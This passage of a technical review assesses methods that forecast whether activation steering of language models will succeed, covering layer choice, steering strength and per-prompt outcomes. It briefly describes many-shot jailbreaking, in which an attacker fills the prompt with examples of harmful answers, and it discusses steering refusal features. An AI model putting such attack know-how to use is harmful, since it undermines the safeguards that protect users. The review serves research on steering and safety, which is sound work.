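| Label-free stability (S_free) | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| S_label, with class separation held fixed | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The Fisher discriminant measures class separation, much like d′ in the previous section.

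Label-free stability predicted well only on the artificial sentences. Sentiment is one of the few things that vary in those sentences, so an embedder whose geometry is consistent at all probably represents sentiment consistently. Real reviews also differ in topic, length and style. The correlation for MNLI is 0.35 in the paper's text and 0.22 in its table, but neither is statistically significant.

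This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, since an embedder's representations can be geometrically stable without being easy to steer. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju found something similar in 170 image models. On three of six datasets, the DINOv2 family ranked first or second of 36 families for estimated usefulness but last or next to last for label-free stability.

### What the embedder test measured

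The high correlations for S_label are less impressive than they look, because of how Raju defined steering. The classifier calls a sentence positive if

w · e + b > 0

where e is the embedding. Moving every embedding by α along w/|w| adds α|w| to the left side for every sentence. That is equivalent to changing b, the classifier's threshold. A large enough push gives every sentence the same label, and on balanced data with two classes the accuracy falls to 50 per cent. The largest fall is then

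original accuracy − 50%

A large enough push lowers the classifier's accuracy to 50 per cent, so an embedder whose classifier starts at 90 per cent loses 40 points and one that starts at 60 per cent loses 10. If embeddings have length 1, a push of 2 is always large enough. Raju rescaled embeddings to length 1 in a later experiment but does not say whether this experiment also used rescaled embeddings. If it did, "steerability" here is the classifier's starting accuracy minus 50 points, and any good measure of class separation should predict it.

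Raju uses partial correlations to address the point about separation. After controlling for class separation, measured by the Fisher discriminant and a second score, S_label still correlated with steering at 0.62 to 0.76. Raju concludes that stability contributes something beyond separation. But S_label measures agreement with the labels, not stability, so it may be a more accurate measure of separation than the two controls.

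A made-up example shows that this could produce the reported numbers. Suppose S_label and the fall in accuracy each correlate at 0.98 with an embedder's true class separation, the two controls each correlate with it at 0.90, and all the errors are independent. S_label would then correlate with the fall in accuracy at 0.96, and each control would at 0.88, almost exactly as on SST-2. The partial correlation for S_label, given both controls, would be 0.72, close to the reported 0.76, even though stability plays no part.

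The effects were also small on MNLI, the hardest task. Classifier directions lowered accuracy 10.8 times as much as random directions on the artificial sentences, 2.7 times as much on SST-2, and only 1.3 times as much on MNLI. S_label averaged 0.60, 0.23 and 0.02 on the three tasks. The correlation of 0.97 on MNLI is therefore computed from small differences between embedders in a weak effect.

Another weakness of the artificial sentences is that they repeat. Raju's grammar can produce only 512 different sentences, and the dataset has 1,000, so many probably appear in both the part used for measurement and the part used for steering.

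### Drift between base and instruct models

Raju proposes the label-free approach for a different job, which is detecting how much post-training has changed a model. This part of the study used text generators: 23 pairs of models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters, most of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Raju ran both models on 200 prompts, averaged each prompt's activations in the last layer, and computed

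drift = 1 − ρ(D_base, D_tuned)

For comparison, Raju used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of how similar two sets of activations are. Let K be the table of dot products between every pair of inputs in one model, after subtracting the mean activation, and let M be the same table for the other model. Basic linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

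CKA = (K · M) / (|K| |M|)

The average drift was 25.1 per cent by rank correlation and 12.9 per cent by 1 − CKA. The gap was largest in the Llama pairs, where the two measures gave 34.0 and 6.5 per cent respectively. Raju infers that CKA does not capture much of the change, partly because rotating a model's activations leaves the CKA score the same.

However, rotation can't explain the gap, because it also leaves the distances between full vectors unchanged, as the first section noted, and the drift formula uses full matrices, not split halves. A more likely reason is that rank correlation counts every pair of inputs equally, whereas CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most.

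The two percentages are also on different scales. When Raju added random noise to models' activations, the drift score was still 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as 1 − CKA, so much of the twofold gap may come from the difference in scale. This difference may also help explain why Raju found that the drift score gave earlier warning of damage in 19 of 26 embedders, since a score that runs higher crosses a fixed 5 per cent threshold sooner. As noise increased, both scores tracked the loss of accuracy about equally well, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.94.

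One of the 23 pairs happens to provide a baseline, because neither model in it is instruction-tuned. It compares Pythia-1B with a version pretrained separately on the same data with duplicates removed. Drift in the distances was 10.6 per cent for this pair, about the same as instruction tuning caused in Qwen2-0.5B (10.9 per cent).

None of this shows whether an old steering vector still works, and Raju did not steer any of the 23 pairs. A rotation would leave the drift at zero but could make the vector useless. A vector may also still work after a large drift. In the Llama family, where distances changed a great deal, Du and colleagues found that a truthfulness vector from the base model worked almost unchanged after post-training.

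### The Linear Accessibility Profile

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tests forecasts on language models as they predict text. Its Linear Accessibility Profile relies on the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. The profile has three parts for each layer ℓ:

A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the output layer, applied to h_ℓ, ranks the correct token first

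Δ(ℓ) = A_mlp(ℓ) − A_lin(ℓ)

λ(ℓ) = average of |f(h_ℓ + αε) − f(h_ℓ)| / α

The linear accessibility A_lin requires no training. A_mlp is the same share after a small neural network is trained to correct the activation, so the probe gap Δ measures how much information the output layer cannot yet use. The perturbation sensitivity λ measures how much the final logits change when the activation is moved slightly in a random direction. In its definition, f is the rest of the model, ε is a random direction of length 1, and α is 1 per cent of the activation's length.

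The main experiment used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and five families of prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of", that have one-token answers. Each family had one target answer, such as "November". The steering vector was the mean activation for prompts with that answer minus the mean for all other prompts. The experiment added this vector to the activations for the other prompts and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose.

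| Family | Correlation of A_lin with the effect, across layers | Same, with depth held fixed | Correlation of λ with the effect | Prompts with the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word changes | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.74 | 4 |
| Analogies | 0.87 | 0.65 | −0.92 | 3 |
| Sequences | 0.81 | 0.87 | −0.83 | 10 |
| Geography | 0.76 | 0.37 | −0.73 | 56 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.99 | 74 |
| All five pooled | 0.78 | 0.51 | −0.71 | |

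A_lin was zero in every family up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The effect of steering also grew with depth, so any quantity that rises towards the output would correlate with that effect. When depth is held fixed, the pooled correlation falls to 0.51 and the result for geography is no longer significant. The two highest raw correlations come from vectors that represent only three or four prompts on one side, fewer than the ten the paper recommends.

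Steering at the layer with the highest A_lin, excluding the last layer, achieved at least 99.6 per cent of the best possible effect in every family. Always steering layer 24 did nearly as well, achieving 79 to 100 per cent. The last layer is excluded because A_lin for geography peaks there, even though steering that layer had almost no effect.

A_lin may be more useful for choosing concepts. The paper builds 25 further concept families, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and a similar number of prompts for each answer. In five models, a family's highest A_lin at any layer correlated with its best steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 across 23 or 24 of these families. Part of this correlation comes from families where both values are close to zero. Among families with a peak A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93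 in Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. These figures are rough because only 9 to 14 families were left in each model.

A developer could also screen concepts on a small model. A_lin in Qwen-1.5B had a correlation of 0.85 with the effect of steering in Llama-8B. Tan and colleagues likewise found that datasets that are easy to steer in one model are mostly easy to steer in others.

The paper combines A_lin and A_mlp into three regimes.

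| A_mlp | A_lin | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept is absent, and no method can work |
| High | Low | Difference in means fails, but another method might work |
| High | High | Difference in means works |

The paper tested only difference-in-means steering, so the forecasts about other methods are untested. The last row also has exceptions. In Gemma-2-2B, the concept of whether a number is odd or even had a peak A_lin of 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. Applying the output layer directly to the steering vector ranked the target word below more than 13,000 other tokens.

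### Information that is present but not yet steerable

The nonlinear probe often decoded the answer many layers before steering worked. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," it decoded the answer on most prompts at layer 1, but A_lin stayed below 0.1 until layer 19. The gap was 15 layers for geography and 10 for arithmetic.

The paper's explanation is that the steering vector is not yet aligned with the output. An early layer may store the information along other directions, and later layers convert it into the coordinates that the output layer uses.

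This can't be the whole explanation, since later layers should convert an early push as well. They might not if the conversion depends on several parts of the activation and the steering vector supplies only one of them. Later layers may also fetch the answer from earlier words in the prompt, which would override a push made before that point. Steering each token separately could test this.

The probe may also make the model appear to compute the answer earlier than it does. "Wednesday" determines "Thursday", so a probe trained on 80 per cent of the prompts could learn the sequence as a lookup table. It would then score well at layer 1 even if the model had not yet computed the answer.

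A linear probe was a poor guide to steering too. The paper reports accuracy above 93 per cent at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. The gap between reading a concept and steering it may be smaller than this suggests, because the groups were very unequal in size. If the probe separated prompts with the chosen answer from the rest, always guessing "the rest" would have scored between 88 and 99 per cent.

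Other studies give better evidence that detecting a concept is different from controlling it. In a hallucination test in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction separates fake cases from real ones perfectly, but the direction used to intervene separates them much less well. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.12 to 0.20 in four models. The paper rejects using this cosine to predict steerability, because many directions can detect the concept and the cosine depends on which one the researcher picks.

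Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6 per cent accuracy, against 66.7 per cent for always guessing the more common kind. Liu tried 29 steering set-ups on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The probe's confidence on a question had no correlation with the effect of steering (−0.002). The probe barely beat guessing, so the failure of steering is less surprising than it would be for a concept the model represents clearly.

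A_lin can only be used for concepts with a single correct next token, which honesty and refusal lack. For refusal, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* instead measures how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless requests. Across eight layers, this separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the effect of steering, and steering already worked in the middle of the network.

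High A_lin may also predict shallow steering. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, a vector for "Paris" changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". A vector added so close to the output may mostly promote the word "Paris" without changing what the model represents about London.

### Sensitivity to small perturbations

Of the measures in the profile, the perturbation sensitivity λ comes closest to measuring stability. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* interprets a high λ as a sign that a layer is unstable and that steering there will have unpredictable effects. Within families, λ correlates strongly with the effect of steering, from −0.73 to −0.99.

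However, these correlations may mostly reflect how far each layer is from the output, because λ changes with depth and the paper does not show the correlations with depth held fixed. In the arithmetic prompts, λ fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then rose to 1,469 at the last layer. A push in an early layer passes through more layers, which can amplify it. Activations also tend to grow longer with depth, which weakens the effect of a push of fixed length.

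The experiment also doesn't test the paper's interpretation, because it measured the average rise in the target's probability rather than how much that rise varied between prompts. To test whether λ forecasts unpredictable steering, one would compare λ with the spread of effects, or with the share of anti-steerable inputs, at layers where the average effect is similar.

### Choosing a layer from the training pairs

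Other methods choose a layer using the same contrasting pairs that produce the steering vector. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on six persona tasks in five chat models. They extracted each vector from about 700 pairs and tested it on 100 other examples. The table gives the average percentage probability of the target answer when they steered a single layer.

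| Model | No steering | Random layer | Highest separation | Separation plus agreement | Widest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Mean | 75.3 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.0 |

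Choosing the layer that best separates the two sets of examples was no better on average than choosing at random. Separation may help to rank datasets, as Braun and colleagues found, but not layers. Using directional agreement as well as separation gained about one percentage point over a random choice. In the two larger Qwen models, the choice of method hardly mattered.

The last column shows results for the new method. It puts all coordinates on a common scale, plots each pair's difference as a point, and measures the total length of the shortest network of lines that connects the points. The total is large when the differences vary widely. A second version, which compares only the directions of the differences, raised the score for Qwen 3B to 71.8 per cent and made little difference elsewhere.

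It is odd that this method works, because it favours layers where the differences within pairs are inconsistent from one pair to the next. Part of this inconsistency comes from the question format rather than the trait, since the differences form two groups depending on which answer is the target. The method may therefore pick layers where the model has begun to represent its answer.

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prefer layers where the pairs agree. They tested 20 concepts, such as apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. For each concept, they combined 5 pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions, which gives 500 differences, and computed the average pairwise cosine between these differences at the last token of the prompt. With this many differences, the average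 is roughly the square of the directional agreement defined earlier, so a value of 0.25 corresponds to an agreement of about 0.5.

They used this average to narrow a search over layers and strengths, in which a judge model scored the steered text from 0 to 100. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement reached 95 per cent of the best score in 8.2 trials, down from 13.7. The final score changed by only 0.16 points on average, but it fell noticeably for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. Some of the reduction in trials could come simply from having fewer layers to search. Comparing the method with a search of the middle 15 layers would show how much the agreement scores add.

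Robertson and colleagues also forecast which concepts will be difficult, using a ratio they call granularity:

granularity = average cosine between differences for the same question / average cosine between all differences

Suppose the cosine averages 0.6 for the same question and 0.3 overall. Granularity is then 2, meaning the instructions produce similar changes on the same question, but the changes differ between questions. A value near 1 means one direction suits all questions about equally well. Granularity correlated at −0.46 with the best steering score, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in that score between concepts. It still helps distinguish a badly designed set of instructions from a concept that needs different changes on different inputs.

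The two studies recommend nearly opposite rules for choosing a layer. Nguyen and colleagues measured answer probabilities with the vector at its original length, whereas Robertson and colleagues tuned the strength and scored text the model wrote. Testing both rules on the same concepts, with the strength tuned at each layer, would show whether the disagreement comes from the tasks or from the rules.

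### Comparing the forecasts

The measures differ in what they require and in how close their tests come to ordinary steering.

| Measure | What it needs | What it forecasts | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free stability | Any set of inputs | Which models can be steered | Sentence embedders; failed on natural text |
| Label-based agreement | Labelled inputs | Which models can be steered | Sentence embedders, by a classifier's accuracy |
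| Linear accessibility | Prompts with one-token answers | Layers and concepts | Next-token probabilities in several language models |
| Perturbation sensitivity | Repeated runs with random pushes | Layers | Five prompt families in one model |
| Spread of differences | Contrasting pairs | Layers | Answer probabilities in five chat models |
| Agreement before writing | Contrasting pairs | Layers worth searching | Written text in three chat models |
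| Granularity | Several instructions for each question | Difficult concepts | Written text in three chat models |

For a trait such as honesty in free text, only the measures based on contrasting pairs apply directly. They can shorten a search, but the search is still needed. For a one-word factual answer, linear accessibility is better supported by evidence and takes little compute.

A researcher could also use linear accessibility to test the link between training and steering, by computing it at each of Pythia's checkpoints, steering the same checkpoints, and recording how much the steering vector had turned since the previous checkpoint. If accessibility predicted when steering began to work and the turning did not, a concept's alignment with the output layer would matter more to steering than the stability of its direction.

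All these measures predict either an average over inputs or the best result for a concept. None was tested on predicting how often a vector backfires. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* instead tries to predict, before the model has finished its answer, whether a single steering attempt will succeed.

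## Predicting the right strength and the outcome for a given prompt

Even a good steering vector works only within a range of strengths. Too little strength leaves the answer unchanged, and too much makes the text repetitive or incoherent. This range can be narrow. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) added a difference-in-means vector at every layer of Gemma-2-2B to steer it towards the 500 concepts of *AxBench*, which scores steered answers from 0 to 2. At a strength of 0.04 times the activation's usual length, the average score was 0.207, the best they got from any vector extracted without training. At 0.08, the text became incoherent and the score fell to 0.017.

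A strength of 0.04 is small for one layer, but the pushes from 26 layers add up in the residual stream. When Gröger and colleagues steered only layer 20, the best strength was 0.4 and the score was 0.180. They used one strength for all concepts, so some concepts may have failed because they needed a different one. Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept and scored 0.178 at the same layer. The two tests used different instructions and reply lengths, but the similar scores suggest that tuning the strength for each concept may not improve the score much on this benchmark.

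### The usable window

Gröger and colleagues measured the range of useful strengths in 18 models. They trained one steering vector per layer, with the model's weights frozen. Training sets a vector's length as well as its direction, which gives a natural reference strength. They then lengthened or shortened the trained vectors. The table shows averages for four traits: answering in bullet points, in French, as a pirate and as a grumpy critic. Adherence measures how much closer the answers come to reference answers with the trait, so 0 means no improvement.

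| Multiple of trained strength | Adherence | Distance from ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.434 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 1.79 |
| 4 | −0.011 | 2.34 |

In the last column, a value of 1 means that a steered activation is as far from its nearest unsteered neighbours as those neighbours are from each other. The traits appeared only when steering moved activations outside their ordinary range, and disappeared when it moved them much further, probably because the later layers never learned to process activations so far from those that occurred in training.

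Steering kept at least half of its effect between 0.70 and 1.66 times the trained strength, though the width of this range depended on the trait. At twice the trained strength, bullet points kept 58 per cent of their peak effect and French kept 35 per cent, but the pirate and critic traits scored below the unsteered model.

Errors in direction mattered less than errors in strength. When the researchers turned a vector towards a random direction, it kept at least half its effect up to about 44 degrees, a cosine of 0.72. Most of the loss came from the smaller component along the trained direction, so increasing the strength could partly make up for the turn. At 45 degrees, doubling the strength raised adherence slightly, from 0.231 to 0.248, whereas doubling the strength of an unturned vector lowered it sharply.

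This supports the earlier suggestion that an old steering vector works on a later checkpoint mainly through its component along the current direction. But the direction of the turn also matters, because turning the vector towards another trait's vector halved the effect at only 26 degrees. A vector that drifts into a part of activation space the model barely uses may therefore lose less of its effect than one that drifts towards another concept's vector.

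### A sigmoid response to strength

Within the usable window, the response to steering can follow a simple curve. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's behaviour as a sign of its belief in a concept, such as the belief that it should answer as a psychopath. Examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, and steering changes how probable the model considers the concept before it sees any evidence. In log-odds, the two effects add up:

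log-odds = a·c + b + g·N^(1−α)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Here c is the steering strength, a is how strongly the model responds to it, and b is the log-odds without steering or examples. N is the number of examples in the prompt, g sets how much they count, and α makes each extra example count for less than the last.

The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis. If the log-odds of a concept depend linearly on the activation's component along the concept direction, adding c times that direction changes the log-odds by a fixed amount per unit of c, whatever the input. The concept's probability then follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) as c varies.

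Suppose a = 2, b = −4, g = 1 and α = 0.5. The formula gives these probabilities of showing the behaviour:

| Steering strength | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Each unit of strength adds 2 to the log-odds throughout the table, but raising the strength from 0 to 1 increases the probability by 10 percentage points with no examples and by 38 with four. A vector that seems harmless in a test with short prompts could therefore have a large effect when the prompt already makes the same behaviour more likely.

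The formula also gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

N* = [ −(a·c + b) / g ]^(1/(1−α))

In this example, N* is 16 without steering, 4 at a strength of 1, and 36 at a strength of −1. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers. Steering against the behaviour would raise the number of examples the attacker needs, but the behaviour could still appear suddenly once the prompt is long enough.

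### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of yes-or-no questions, three about harmful personalities such as psychopathy and two about nihilistic beliefs. They used up to 128 examples in the prompt and 33 steering strengths, and averaged the results over 100 random prompts for each combination. They fitted the formula's four constants to the results at most of the strengths and predicted the results at the rest.

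The predicted probabilities correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the predicted values of N* with the observed values at 0.97. The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. It fell to 0.87 for traits the model already tends to show. Between strengths of −1 and 1, the effect on probability was nearly linear.

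These correlations are high partly because the test was easy. Many of the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so predicting the result at one strength often meant interpolating between two measured neighbours on a smooth curve. A harder test would be to fit the constants at a few low strengths and predict the results at high ones, or to predict the value of *a* for a concept that nobody has steered.

The formula also can't predict the range of strengths in which it holds. That range was −3 to 3 for the harmful personalities, but only −1.5 to 1.5 for the nihilistic beliefs. Far outside these ranges, the model's answers returned to chance level, even with long prompts full of examples. Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, which may represent the concepts differently or not at all.

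The main limitation for reliability is that Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages. Their theory implies that a vector moves the log-odds of every input by the same amount, but Tan and colleagues found slopes that varied widely between inputs and were often negative. A formula fitted to the average of inputs A and B from the first section could predict that average almost perfectly while getting the direction wrong for input B. The target answer was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half, so averaging would also hide much of any bias towards either word.

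The good fit also doesn't prove that steering and examples in the prompt work through the same mechanism, since two separate mechanisms could both add to the final log-odds. Gröger and colleagues found that the average change in activations caused by examples was nearly perpendicular to the average change caused by training the model on the same behaviour. The change from examples also reproduced less of the behaviour by itself.

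### Angle and length

Adding a vector to an activation changes the activation's direction and length. The same vector turns a long activation less than a short one, so its effect varies across tokens whose activations differ in length.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the two changes. Let r be the activation's original length, s the steering direction, and u the direction of everything in the activation that is perpendicular to s, with s and u both of length 1. They set the new activation to

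h′ = β·r·( t·s + √(1 − t²)·u )

where t is the cosine the operator wants between the activation and the steering direction, and β multiplies the length. At β = 1, the activation turns but keeps its length. Plain addition also turns the activation, but usually makes it longer. For an activation that starts perpendicular to s, the numbers are:

| Target cosine t | Push needed, as a fraction of r | Length after plain addition |
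|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.005 r |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.05 r |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.15 r |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.40 r |

When steering is gentle, it makes little difference whether one turns the activation or adds a vector to it, because adding lengthens the activation by only 5 per cent even at a cosine of 0.3. At a cosine of 0.7, the two methods differ a great deal.

Aparin and Gaintseva studied seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first found that the concepts were encoded in the direction of the activations. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 did almost as well as probes trained on the original activations, while probes given only the length were close to chance.

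Length instead affected the quality of the text. When the researchers kept t fixed and varied β from 0.9 to 1.2, steering shifted truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity by nearly the same amount, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, changed. A modest increase in length lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. At t = 0.7, the best value in every test was β = 1.2, the largest they tried, so an even longer activation might have been better. In the table's example, β = 1.4 would be plain addition.

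Their explanation is that turning an activation without lengthening it shrinks the part that represents everything else. At t = 0.7 and β = 1, the part perpendicular to s falls to 71 per cent of its former size, whereas at β = 1.2 it keeps 86 per cent. But each layer rescales its input, so the next layer would receive the same proportions of s and everything else at either length. A longer activation probably helps because it is larger relative to what later layers add to it.

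An operator could therefore choose t to control the concept and then adjust β to protect the quality of the text. Setting t separately for each token also makes the steering more even, which should matter most in Gemma, where activation lengths varied more than in the Llama and Qwen models. The effect on behaviour may still be uneven, because a model can respond in opposite ways to two inputs with the same cosine. The experiments steered only one layer in each model, three quarters of the way through the network.

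### Forecasting strength from a sparse autoencoder

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) try to predict the necessary strength from the weights of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They define a feature's minimum effective strength as the lowest tested strength that raises the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They tested strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20.

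The main measure is neighbour density, the average cosine between a feature's direction and the 50 most similar directions in the same SAE. A second measure is the cosine with the single nearest direction. The idea is that pushing along one feature also pushes along its neighbours. At a strength of 3, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.4 receives a push of 1.2. If the neighbours also promote refusal, steering with the feature should take less strength.

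The table shows the rank correlation between neighbour density and minimum effective strength. The columns differ in whether they include features that never reached the threshold.

| Model and layer | SAE features | Responsive features only | All tested features | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 16,000 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 65,000 | −0.44 | −0.39 | 0.69 |
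| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 16,000 | −0.51 | −0.22 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 16,000 | −0.55 | −0.52 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 16,000 | −0.33 | −0.26 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 131,000 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.65 |

Crowded features tended to need less strength. AUROC here measures how well the forecast separates features that work at a strength of 3 or less from those that need more. To check whether the results could be due to chance, Khan and colleagues shuffled the measures among features 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the shuffled correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.23 across the Gemma conditions in the table.

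The results for all tested features are more useful, because a developer doesn't know in advance which features will respond. Across all of them, the relationship at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B is only just stronger than chance. It disappeared at layer 24, close to the output, where the strengths tested often destroyed the text. In Qwen3-8B the relationship reversed, with a correlation of 0.28 for all features, because crowded features more often failed to reach the threshold.

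The forecasts rank features but don't predict a usable strength. A regression on the geometric measures and a measure of how often features are active together explained at most 7 per cent of the variation in minimum effective strength (on a logarithmic scale). This is partly because the list of strengths was coarse. With the smaller SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 responsive features had a minimum of 2, 3 or 5, so starting every search at 3 would have been close for nearly all of them.

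Khan and colleagues found some support for their explanation. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal feature as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. But this also suggests a simpler explanation, that features close to the refusal direction are good at causing refusal. And if crowded features work by activating their neighbours, they may have more side effects, but the researchers left that question for later work.

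A program can compute neighbour density from the SAE's weights without any steering, but the test did not rely on the weights alone. Before computing the correlations, the researchers briefly activated each candidate feature and discarded those that barely changed the model's output. They also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which missed over 40 per cent of the refusals that an independent judge found.

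Gröger and colleagues tested a different forecast, made without steering, of whether any constant vector can make a model follow a given rule. They used four models and six rules, such as sorting lists of made-up words by first letter or number of vowels. A trained steering vector worked only when a linear probe could already read the answer from the unsteered model. The probe's accuracy correlated at 0.98 with the steered model's, largely because the results clustered into successes and near-chance scores. The forecast can rule out tasks where steering would fail, but it doesn't predict which strength to use.

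### Forecasting the outcome from the first few tokens

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* makes its forecast after steering has begun. Its test set contains 1.42 million steered answers. A judge model labelled each answer as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer no longer addresses the prompt). People agreed well with the labels on a sample of 600.

The success rate rose and then fell as strength increased. It averaged only 16 to 22 per cent over the 45 strengths tested for difference-in-means vectors. The best range of strengths differed widely between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. In two of the models, linear-probe vectors needed about 20 times the strength of difference-in-means vectors, so raw strengths can't be reused across methods either.

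To make a forecast, the method generates up to six tokens with steering. It then runs the same tokens through the model without steering and compares the activations at seven layers, from the steered layer onwards. Because the text is identical, any difference comes from the steering vector. If h̃ is the steered activation, h the unsteered one and v the vector, the main measurements are

- cos(h̃, v), how closely the steered activation points along the vector
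- cos(h̃ − h, v), how much of the change still follows the vector
- cos(h̃, h), how much of the original direction remains
- |h̃ − h|, how far the activation has moved

Other measurements track how these quantities change from one token to the next. A classifier made of many small decision trees predicts one of the three outcomes from these measurements, the steering strength and the vector's length.

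The classifier trained on 120 of the 150 concepts. The table gives its macro-F1 score for difference-in-means vectors, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. Random guessing would score at most about 33.

| Information given to the classifier | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, familiar concepts | 79.9 | 81.0 | 79.6 |
| Everything, 30 new concepts | 70.3 | 68.8 | 72.4 |
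| Only the four main measurements, new concepts | 72.4 | 71.5 | 72.2 |
| Only strength and vector length, new concepts | 56.2 | 52.0 | 64.1 |

The last row is the right baseline because we would already expect very weak and very strong steering to fail. Using the activations improved on that baseline by 8 to 20 points on new concepts. Most of the useful information came from the first two tokens, and the direction the activation moved mattered more than how far it moved.

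The classifier was best at identifying oversteered answers, where the text was ruined, and caught 87 to 93 per cent of them. It was worst at identifying successful answers, mistaking 20 to 37 per cent of them for understeered ones. This error is reasonable, because a faint trace of a concept can be hard to distinguish from none.

The forecasts can shorten the search for a strength. For each prompt and concept, the method ranks the strengths by their predicted chance of success, then generates full answers in that order until the judge accepts one. With at most 20 full answers, it achieved about 98 per cent of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating about 11 per cent as many tokens. It used about 40 per cent as many tokens as trying strengths from weakest to strongest and stopping at the first success, which is a fairer comparison.

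These savings are useful when an operator can make several attempts and have a judge check them, but they don't mean that the method can pick the right strength the first time. The method also can't specifically predict a backfire, because answers in which steering suppressed the concept get the same "understeered" label as answers in which it had no effect. A fourth label, for answers that show less of the concept than the unsteered answer, would let the classifier learn the difference.

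### Stability and the width of the window

None of these forecasts uses training stability, extraction stability or directional agreement. Neighbour density, which describes how crowded the directions in one SAE are, may still be related to stability, since *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* links crowding to whether a feature recurs with other random seeds. One could test whether recurring features need less strength than others with the same density. The early-token method tracks whether the effect of steering drifts during an answer, but that is a property of one steered run, not of the concept's direction.

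The closest evidence on training comes from Gröger and colleagues, who measured the size of the region in which steering works at six stages of OLMo-2-7B for ten behaviours. At each stage, they trained three vectors for each behaviour from different random seeds and tested a grid of vectors on the plane through those three. They recorded the share of the grid where steering kept at least half of its best effect.

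| Stage of OLMo-2-7B | Share of the plane where steering works |
|---|---|
| 449 billion tokens | 0.13 |
| End of the first pretraining stage (3.9 trillion tokens) | 0.17 |
| Finished base model | 0.40 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.78 |
| After preference training | 0.80 |
| Final instruct model | 0.79 |

The region grew little over most of pretraining, then more than doubled during the short final stage and almost doubled again with fine-tuning. Preference training did not shrink it, although it did shrink the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors in OLMo-3. This could be because the study deals mostly with languages, personas and output formats, which preference training is less likely to discourage.

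The comparison between stages could mislead because the three trained vectors set the scale of the plane. If the vectors lay closer together in later models, a region of the same size would fill more of the plane. Measuring the region's size relative to the activation's length would avoid this.

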